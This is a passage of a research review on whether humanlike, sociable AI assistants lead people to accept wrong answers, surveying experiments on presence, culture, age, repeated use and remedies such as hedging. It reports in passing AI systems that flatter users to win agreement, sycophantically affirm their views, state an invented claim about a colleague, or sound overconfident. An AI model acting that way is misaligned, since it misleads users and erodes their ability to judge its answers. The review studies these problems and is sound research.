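People behaved more sociably towards Hugo than towards COCCO. They sent him 39 goodbye messages and sent COCCO 4. Their messages to him were more than twice as long, and they rated him as adapting better to them. But they also sent him 75 messages defending their answers, compared with only 4 to COCCO. People may want to explain themselves when somebody is there, and defending an answer may make them more reluctant to abandon it. Social pressure could therefore make people less likely to give in.

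The gap was widest when the assistant gave no reason. People may have assumed that quiz software would have the correct answer, but that a researcher who contradicted them might be testing their confidence. If so, the gap reflects people's judgement of each adviser's knowledge rather than a reaction to presence.

COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve, and Hugo made typing errors. These differences might also have affected the results. The 404 decisions came from only 48 people, so they are less informative than 404 independent ones would be. The assistant contradicted both right and wrong answers, so the percentages measure willingness to change an answer, not overreliance.

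People's assumptions about accuracy might explain much of the AI's advantage in both studies. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, reduced this uncertainty by stating how accurate each adviser was. Sixty people played an assistant physician diagnosing one of two illnesses from a symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses by human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each clinician's diagnosis pointed to the correct illness 66.7% of the time.

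Zhong and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave each source, where 1 is the weight its accuracy justifies. People gave human diagnoses 1.00, AI diagnoses 0.87 and the symptom 1.41. The difference between human and AI advice was statistically significant but tiny in practice. A single AI diagnosis would raise someone's confidence from 50% to about 65%, instead of the 67% its accuracy justified.

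The researchers attribute the extra weight on human advice to normative influence, which means following others to gain acceptance rather than because they are probably right. That is hard to believe here, because the clinicians were entries in an invented medical record and there was nobody to offend. People may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as stated, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. In their second study, which gave advisers different levels of accuracy, the preference for humans disappeared.

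### When people prefer the AI but don't change their decisions

People may judge two advisers very differently without this affecting what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants they might win £97 and had them decide how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as the human advisers.

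People rated the AI much more trustworthy (by 0.92 standard deviations), rational (0.98) and convincing (0.91) than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and shared more facts about the charity. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. It remains possible that the AI reduced donations by up to about £8 compared with human advisers.

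The experiment is a poor test of whether people follow a trusted adviser, because the AI and human advisers suggested similar amounts when they suggested one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average). The AI also affirmed what people already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. If someone plans to give £20 and the adviser calls that reasonable, trusting the adviser won't change the donation. There was also no correct amount to give, so the experiment couldn't detect overreliance.

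The experiment by Maier and colleagues is an even poorer test of presence, which was not among its main measures. The researchers promised participants that there was no deception, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they were doing so. The rest thought they were talking to a machine. Donations still didn't differ significantly when the researchers kept only the people who believed they had a human adviser. But belief wasn't randomly assigned, so those who believed may have had different conversations from those who didn't.

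The 64% also means that researchers making other comparisons can't assume that labelling an adviser as human makes people feel that a human is there, especially now that people expect to meet chatbots in text conversations. They need to ask participants who they thought they were talking to and how present that adviser felt.

### Companions and machines

Researchers can also change what people think an AI is without changing the AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far such models had each of 40 mental capacities.

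People who saw the companion video attributed more mind to language models than the other groups did, both in cognitive capacities such as reasoning (an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47) and in emotional ones (2.15, compared with 1.62). But they reported significantly less trust in the models than people who saw the tool video, averaging 4.31 compared with 4.77. The other two groups fell in between.

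The first experiment didn't measure reliance, so nine months later Chen and colleagues ran another with 604 people. After watching the same videos, or none, participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Independently, half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that divers could visit a sunken city and then that diving there was banned.

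| Group | Agreed with Theta's answer |
|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |

The companion video again changed the mental capacities people attributed to language models, but none of the videos significantly affected overall agreement. One possible reason is that the companion video raised both the intelligence and the experience people attributed to the models. If the associations Colombatto and colleagues found were causal, the two increases would push advice-taking in opposite directions.

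The experiment might also have been too small to detect the effect of attributed intelligence alone. The companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point out of 7, or roughly 9 points on the 1-to-100 scale. At the rate Colombatto and colleagues found, that would increase switching by only about 3 percentage points, while the confidence interval for the companion group's agreement rate extended about 5 percentage points in each direction.

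The clearest effect was on answers that contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of these, compared with about 64% in the other groups, but were about as willing as the others to accept consistent answers. They seem to have been better at noticing a flaw, not just more suspicious in general.

This supports part of the reduced-vigilance explanation, since thinking about how a system works apparently made people more alert. It doesn't show that thinking of an AI as a companion makes people less alert, because the companion group did not clearly differ from the group that saw no video. Being alert to contradictions also wouldn't protect people from consistent wrong answers. Across all groups, people agreed with wrong answers at least as often as right ones (80% and 71%), probably because the researchers chose questions that few people could answer.

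### Which explanations fit which tasks

Beliefs about competence best explain the results on factual questions that people can't easily check. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) adds experimental evidence for such beliefs. In seven small experiments, people watched a human or an AI make decisions, mostly about which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. People thought the AI was more confident even when it behaved identically to the human. The difference was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions. Changing what people believed about the agents' abilities also changed how confident the agents seemed, so prior beliefs were at least partly responsible for the difference.

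The halo and the belief in machine objectivity both involve competence, but they predict opposite effects of sociable design. Both could be right if they apply to different social cues. In Mizrak and colleagues' experiment, participants switched more often when the AI said it understood their choice. That message might have made the AI seem more perceptive without making it seem less like a machine. A human voice or a friendly persona, by contrast, could make an AI seem more like a person without suggesting that it knows more. Researchers could test this by varying the message and the voice separately while keeping the same right and wrong answers in every version.

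Machines seem to lose their advantage on questions of taste or feeling, although the evidence is mostly the slight lean towards the human in the Milan study. Moral questions don't fit neatly with either factual questions or questions of taste. Scott-Sharoni's participants followed the robotic agent more on moral questions, whereas a belief that machines are good at facts and bad at feelings would predict the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI that gave reasons for its moral judgements influenced people about as much as a human majority did. People may treat some moral questions as problems with better or worse answers, where a machine's reasoning could help.

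Social pressure has the least support as an explanation for why people accept a chatbot's answers. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* attributes the human majority's influence to concern about social consequences, but concludes that people who read the AI's reasons really changed their minds. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* cites earlier work in which humans exerted more pressure to fit in than computers or robots did, though all three were similarly influential as sources of information. Neither paper rules out that people follow advice to be polite to a voice assistant or robot that can see what they do. To test for this, researchers could have a sociable assistant give everyone the same advice, then let half the participants make their final choice where the assistant can't see it.

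The woman in the kitchen may take the assistant's question about how long she has had the headache as a sign that it has also considered her warfarin. This is a more plausible danger than politeness, which is unlikely to make her take the tablet because she decides at the medicine cupboard, after the conversation has ended.

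## Does the effect vary with age, culture and length of use?

Humanlike design may raise trust in some countries and lower it in others, but the evidence for any single country is weak. In the US, the youngest adults rate AI as less humanlike and less trustworthy than older adults do, but adding a voice seems to affect all generations about equally. The few studies that followed people for days or weeks mostly measured attachment rather than whether people accept wrong answers.

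### Ten countries

Most experiments on humanlike AI take place in one country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 3,500 people, who chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot.

The first study had 1,100 participants in ten countries. They rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), and the average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea. When asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned whether it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet 75% rated it as conscious when a questionnaire item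 raised the idea. This fits Slater's warning that people will readily rate a quality they hadn't thought about before.

The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied both the chatbot's appearance and style and its sociability. In its humanlike form, the chatbot had a name, a human emoji and informal language, and its replies varied in speed and length. Sociability meant showing empathy and warmth, asking follow-up questions and adapting to the user.

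Participants rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points out of 5 more humanlike than the plainest version. The paper's abstract reports an increase in every country sampled, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the US. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study may have been too small to detect an increase in Egypt, India and Japan.

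Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured engagement by ratings and by how much people wrote, and trust by ratings and by a game with real money. In the game, each participant received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. Any points sent were tripled, and the AI then decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. However, they sent more messages to the most humanlike version, by 0.25 standard deviations.

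In Brazil, humanlike design raised people's self-reported trust in the chatbot, their inclination to use it again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three ratings fell for the version that had a humanlike appearance and style but no added sociability. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over the six countries. A company that saw only the average might conclude that a name and an informal tone don't affect trust, and then lose users' trust in Japan by adding them.

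But these national results could be due to chance. A comparison between two versions in one country could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of those would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. Ratings of trust and friendship also tend to rise and fall together, so one unusual group of 100 people could produce several significant results at once. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, and they are best treated as a reason to repeat the experiment in Brazil and Japan with far more people.

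They suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. An informal tone from a stranger may also come across differently in Japanese. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis grouped Japan with China and India, and found a stronger correlation between presence and trust there than in Western countries. Whichever explanation is right, that grouping may hide differences within the group.

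The same person can rely on an AI more in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They were more willing to rely on a hesitant reply in Japanese than on its English translation, probably because such hedges are more common in Japanese and so suggest less doubt. Differences between countries in an experiment may therefore come partly from how people interpret the chatbot's wording in each language.

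None of this shows that people in one country over-trust AI more than people in another. The money game tested whether people expected the AI to share its winnings, and the researchers told them that it would try to maximise its own points. A player could sensibly send it nothing and still believe what it said about ibuprofen. In the chats about food, participants didn't have to tell right answers from wrong ones.

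### Four generations

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the 2024 experiment in which some people only read an AI's answers and others also heard them. They compared four generations of US adults, 1,485 people in total. The table shows how each generation's ratings differed from the average of all four.

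| Generation | Humanlike qualities | Overall trustworthiness | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (18–26) | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Millennials (27–42) | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Gen X (43–57) | No clear difference | Higher | Higher |
| Baby Boomers (58–77) | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |

Baby Boomers anthropomorphised the system more than average but thought its answers were less accurate. At least in this age group, seeing an AI as humanlike is evidently separate from believing what it says.

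An earlier abstract of the work, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, gives the sample as 1,530. Despite the title, the experiment didn't measure calibration, because all the answers were accurate as far as the researchers knew. Gen Z's low ratings therefore look like too little trust in this case, though the same low trust might have helped them reject wrong answers if there had been any.

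The generations differed in how humanlike they found the system, but the study did not detect a difference in how they responded to its voice. Hearing the voice raised anthropomorphism by about 0.5 points on a 25-point scale, while Baby Boomers scored about 1.6 points higher than Gen Z with or without it. With about 370 people per generation, the study could reliably detect only a gap of around 0.4 standard deviations between two generations' responses to the voice, and the average response was only about 0.13 standard deviations. It could therefore have missed a difference if the voice had no effect on one generation and twice the average effect on another.

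Older adults were more likely than younger ones to say they would verify answers about medication and health, and less likely to say so for cooking, travel and careers. These were stated intentions, which may differ from what people do. Because the researchers questioned everyone at about the same time, they can't tell whether today's young adults are sceptical because they are young, and may grow out of it, or because they grew up with the internet.

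### What people learn from repeated use

A person who uses an assistant every day could learn when to doubt it, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with psychology students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure about. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others didn't.

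| Gave up a right answer in the fifth conversation | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who found out that the AI had been wrong four times became much more careful. Among those who didn't find out, the AI's record made no significant difference to how often they followed it (the two rates were 38% and 48%). In the second experiment, which gave no feedback and used questions that students were unsure about, the AI persuaded them about 90% of the time whatever its record. Yet students whose AI was always wrong rated it as making more errors than those whose AI was always right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), so they seem to have been a little suspicious without acting on it.

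The 67% is a reason for concern about good assistants as well as bad ones, because an AI that people know has been right before is more persuasive when it makes a mistake. Trusting it more is reasonable, but its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The kitchen assistant may have been right all week about trains and the weather, where people soon notice mistakes, but they may not notice a mistake about drug interactions. If the woman takes the ibuprofen and has no bleeding that night, the assistant's wrong answer will seem correct.

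Jones and colleagues didn't vary how present the AI felt. Conversations were more persuasive than a bare message stating the answer (42% against 17%), but the arguments in them could explain the difference as well as the sense of company. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, but the AI may have flattered students who were already giving in. The conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute each, so five of them are a poor guide to months of use.

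Most longer studies have not included wrong answers from the AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with an AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people then judged new items alone, they were 15 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more fakes.

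If AI use makes people worse at spotting falsehoods, they will also be worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. But everyone in the study used the AI, so fatigue or boredom could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 7 points, which was not significant. The researchers also removed the items the AI got wrong, so there were few if any mistakes for people to accept.

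*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) raises a similar worry on weaker evidence. It followed people through three rounds of problem-solving and found that they consulted AI more on complex problems as the study went on. On the hardest problems in the last round, 64% consulted AI but only 48% of answers were correct. People are more likely both to ask for help with hard problems and to get them wrong, so these figures don't show that the AI misled them.

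In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it was personalised. The researchers also tested whether people would accept impossible suggestions from an AI, but only once, after the last conversation. The results can therefore be used to compare the personalised and ordinary versions, but not to tell whether people became more or less careful over the five days.

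### A feeling that fades while attachment grows

The largest of these trials suggests that something close to felt presence weakens with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user, while others were cold and formal.

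Each week, participants rated how connected and understood they felt, and whether the AI seemed aware of their thoughts and feelings. These questions are similar to parts of the Networked Minds inventory. The relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but scores fell for every version over the month, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. People also found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points to 4. This fits Juquelier and colleagues' finding that presence is more weakly associated with customers' reactions in long-term encounters.

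Self-reported reliance was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, although people didn't find them more helpful. The reliance measure combined acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance more, by 8.6 points. The researchers didn't measure whether the advice was right.

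While the feeling of being understood faded, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with relationship-seeking versions. This is emotional attachment, which can grow without changing how many wrong answers a person accepts. Other long trials have also focused on attachment. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice over four weeks. According to *The User-In-Context Framework*, the type of voice and conversation influenced emotional dependence, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up an earlier trial in which people grew more attached during five weeks of social and emotional use but didn't report becoming more dependent.

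### People who use AI as a companion

Estimates of how many people use AI for company vary with the question asked. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their UK participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, not a companion app. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

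No study seems to have tested whether these users accept more wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of "emotional overreliance" in 63% of the conversations and signs of harm in about 11%. They define overreliance as use that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's independence. This includes letting the AI make important decisions, which is close to over-trust, but the researchers did not judge whether the AI's advice was wrong.

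Long use of an AI companion could make people trust it more or less. Someone who is fond of a companion may not want to doubt it, but after months of conversation they may have caught it forgetting their sister's name or contradicting itself. Comparing companion users with other people wouldn't show whether use changes trust, because people who choose a companion may already be more trusting. A better test would repeat Kirk and colleagues' trial and have every version give the same mixture of right and wrong answers in the first and last weeks. If attachment makes people less careful, acceptance of wrong answers should rise more, or fall less, among people using the relationship-seeking versions than among the others.

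### The same average from different people

A small average effect can mean that everyone reacts a little, that a few people react strongly, or that people react in opposite ways. Suppose users accept 40 of every 100 wrong answers from a plain chatbot and 44 from a sociable one. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | One-fifth of users | Other four-fifths | Average |
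|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sociable chatbot, everyone reacts a little | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Sociable chatbot, a few react strongly | 60 | 40 | 44 |
| Sociable chatbot, reactions are opposite | 68 | 38 | 44 |

If everyone reacts a little, a designer has to weigh a small risk to every user against a more pleasant chatbot. If only a fifth of people react, making the chatbot plainer protects that fifth but gives everyone else a duller product for no benefit. If people react in opposite directions, a plainer chatbot makes most of them slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer. A designer can't tell from the average which of these is true.

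The average effect can also be harder to detect than the effect on the people most at risk. Suppose 1,000 people use each chatbot and each person judges one wrong answer. The experiment would have about a 44% chance of detecting the average rise of 4 points. If a fifth of users reacted strongly, as in the third row, it would have about a 98% chance of detecting their rise of 20 points, but the researchers would need to know in advance who those users were. If the researchers instead searched ages, countries and personalities afterwards, they would probably find some group that seemed vulnerable by chance.

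Age and country may be poor guides to how an individual will react. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, the two groups of countries differed by 0.7 points on average in how humanlike people found the chatbot, but individuals typically differed from their own group's average by about 1.2 points. General trust in chatbots may be a better guide. In Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. This shows who accepts more answers, but not whose behaviour changes when a chatbot becomes more sociable. To find that out, researchers would need to have each participant judge many right and wrong answers from both a plain chatbot and a sociable one.

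## What reduces acceptance of wrong answers from a sociable AI?

The most promising remedy is to mark the answers that are likely to be wrong. In a 2026 experiment, this lowered acceptance of wrong moves in a puzzle by 21 percentage points and of right moves by only 5, but the researchers could do it only because they already knew which moves were wrong. Making a chatbot less warm seems mostly to lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not improve their judgement.

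A good remedy lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, but comparing the two drops in percentage points can be misleading. If people accept nearly all right answers and about half of the wrong ones, becoming more cautious in general will lower acceptance of wrong answers more, because most of the right ones are too believable to reject. Discrimination (d′), a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, accounts for this, so it is the better test.

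### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues tested hedged answers in 2024 with 404 US adults, who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but". A third group saw no hedges.

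People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when it didn't hedge, 74.8% when it hedged in the first person and 77.6% when it hedged impersonally. Only the first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement. They also raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, which was no better than the 74.2% people achieved without the AI.

In the first-person group, people accepted 92% of right answers without a hedge and 89% with one. They accepted 56% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48% with one. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed (d′ was 1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one), even though acceptance fell more for wrong answers. This is to be expected, because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong.

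The first-person group did better overall because they were more careful even with answers that carried no hedge. They accepted 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" reminded them that the AI could be wrong about anything. But the impersonal hedges didn't make people more careful with unhedged wrong answers, and with only eight questions per person the estimates are imprecise.

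The first-person hedges made people less inclined to use the AI (2.91 versus 3.25 out of 5) but didn't make it seem more humanlike. So developers could have an AI use "I" to express doubt without much risk of increasing anthropomorphism.

The way an AI expresses its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". With a hedge as strong as the first, people would reject nearly every wrong answer, but also nearly every right one.

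### Putting the doubt in the right place

Two experiments from 2026 show that the effect of expressing doubt depends heavily on whether the AI does so where it is wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with fixed answers from a language model, half of them right and half wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty scores, while others saw the model's own score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word.

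Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept its move. Those who had only the original messages accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones.

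Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%, while acceptance of right moves stayed at 79%. For some people, they also added hedges, either to about half of the wrong moves or wherever the model's uncertainty was high. The table compares these hedges with the description alone, and the other cues with no cue. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

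| Cue | Right accepted, without → with cue | Wrong accepted, without → with cue | d′, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" at random (Kim and colleagues) | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% | 1.26 → 1.29 |
| "There is uncertainty" at random (Kim and colleagues) | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% | 1.18 → 0.91 |
| Score for whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% | 0.90 → 0.60 |
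| Score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Score for each word (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% | 0.90 → 1.02 |
| Hedge on wrong moves only (Poelitz and colleagues) | 79% → 74% | 57% → 36% | 0.61 → 0.98 |
| Hedge from the model's own uncertainty (Poelitz and colleagues) | 79% → 60% | 57% → 50% | 0.61 → 0.25 |

Only the hedges placed on wrong moves clearly pass the test. The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only 7, the opposite of what a designer would want. On these moves, the model's stated uncertainty predicted its mistakes no better than chance. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, and a newer model's stated uncertainty may be a better guide to its mistakes, but a developer would have to check that before adding hedges.

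The scores in the medical experiment didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Scores for individual words made people agree with the AI more overall. Scores for each step of reasoning made people check less, with 32% clicking a link compared with 56% of those who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone. If the scores are too confident, as they often are, they are a poor substitute for checking.

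*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, measured ratings instead of decisions. It showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, some sources or nothing. The kind of label affected trust only slightly. People also rated wrong answers nearly as accurate as right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5), although one wrong answer gave the maximum daily dose of a blood-pressure drug as 7,400 mg instead of 2,400 mg.

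The labels stopped having an effect once people learned whether the answer was right. This is a minor weakness, since people don't need a label once they know that. It is more worrying that eight users disagreed in interviews about what "confidence" meant. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Chatbots also tend to express too little doubt. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, correct or not. In the puzzle research, three models asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, even though they often chose the wrong piece.

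Precise descriptions may be the more practical remedy for now, because they don't require the AI to know when it is wrong. The kitchen assistant could say, "That's for someone who takes no other medicines," and the woman on warfarin could then compare that with her own situation. This extrapolates from puzzle pieces to drugs, and none of these experiments varied how sociable the AI was, so we don't know whether people pay as much attention to a caveat from a sociable AI.

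### Asking instead of advising

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), it may reduce overreliance but requires more effort. People may tolerate the effort for a question about warfarin, but probably not for every question they ask in a day.

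A chatbot could go further and only ask questions. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) built one that helps students reflect on difficult situations at university. It asks one question at a time, based on what the student has written, and refuses to give advice. Hassan and colleagues argue that this keeps people from trusting it too much.

The pilot study can't show what reduces acceptance of wrong answers, because it measured user experience rather than reliance, and no student had to accept or reject a wrong answer. It had only four students, three who talked to the chatbot and one who didn't. The three scored the system 1.50 on average on a scale from −3 to 3, and the fourth scored it 0.

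Some of the students' comments suggest the opposite. One said that using the chatbot was like "talking with someone real", so a chatbot that refuses to give advice can evidently still feel present. Another said the chatbot tells you that you are thinking correctly whether you are or not. Hassan and colleagues list this comment as evidence that the chatbot avoids flattery, but it sounds more like a complaint that the chatbot agrees with everyone.

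A chatbot that never advises can't give wrong advice, which is an advantage when someone is deciding whether to leave a job, but it is useless to someone who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together. For questions like that, it is better to get people to check the answer carefully. The verification buttons that Liao and Sundar tested lowered belief in false health claims, but their experiment included no true claims, so it didn't test whether the buttons lower belief in those too.

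In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a second AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. People chose where to look, so the second AI may not have caused the higher accuracy, and two AIs can also make the same mistake.

Explaining how the system works might help people notice problems without extra steps. Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to accept answers that contradicted themselves. But half of those answers were right, and the researchers didn't test whether the video had a larger effect on the wrong ones. The video may have taught people to spot contradictions without making them better at spotting errors.

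### Taking out the human touches

Researchers have proposed many ways to make chatbots less humanlike but tested few of them. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists proposals such as replacing "I" with "language models", mentioning the training data and stating who made the system. It also records which proposals had their effects measured. For instance, a 2023 proposal to remove first-person pronouns included no measurement of how people perceived the new wording or how it affected them.

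Cohn and colleagues measured the effect of an AI's use of "I" and found that it made little difference. A guideline against the pronoun would be easy to write, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

A chatbot's claims to have feelings may matter more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which language expressing shared emotion increased social presence when the chatbot was clearly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Removing such language should therefore make an openly artificial chatbot feel less present. The review doesn't address whether people would then accept fewer wrong answers.

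The best evidence on what reduces reliance comes from the experiments comparing warm chatbots with neutral ones. In the trivia experiment, people seemed to accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, from the neutral chatbot than from the warm one. This suggests that a plainer style makes people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The health workers in Rajasthan were an exception, but the neutral chatbot they saw also left out the friend-like chatbot's invented claim about what a colleague had done. Removing that claim may have helped more than removing the friendliness. It is also much easier to justify, because a false report gives people a bad reason to believe an answer.

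Developers should also avoid training methods that make a model less accurate. The warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had this effect. A warm chatbot that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, even if they are no more careful.

Removing praise lowers people's ratings of a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the responses of an AI that affirmed their views 9% higher in quality than those of one that didn't, and trusted its performance 6% to 8% more. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep the praise.

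Too much praise can reduce trust, however. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once they became sycophantic. A developer could probably cut the heaviest flattery without reducing trust.

Removing all warmth would probably have greater drawbacks. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people use chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth predicted how useful people found a chatbot, how close they felt to it and how much they trusted it. The researchers didn't measure how much people confided in the chatbot or whether they kept using it, so we can still only guess how removing warmth would affect someone who needs encouragement to practise a language.

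### Telling people it is an AI

Labeling a conversational partner as an AI corrects the belief that it is human, but users may still feel that something is there, reading and answering what they type. The woman in the kitchen already knows she is talking to a machine, and the humanlike presenter in Huo and colleagues' experiment raised trust despite a permanent "AI-generated" label.

Even detailed knowledge of how a conversational AI works may not weaken the feeling that it is present. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a study in which students felt closer to Alexa, and thought it was more intelligent, after a week of programming workshops. The review also reports ways the philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested to break the illusion, such as having users adjust the chatbot's personality or having the chatbot periodically break character.

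According to the review, a notice at the start of a conversation is still a basic safeguard, but it may not be enough on its own.

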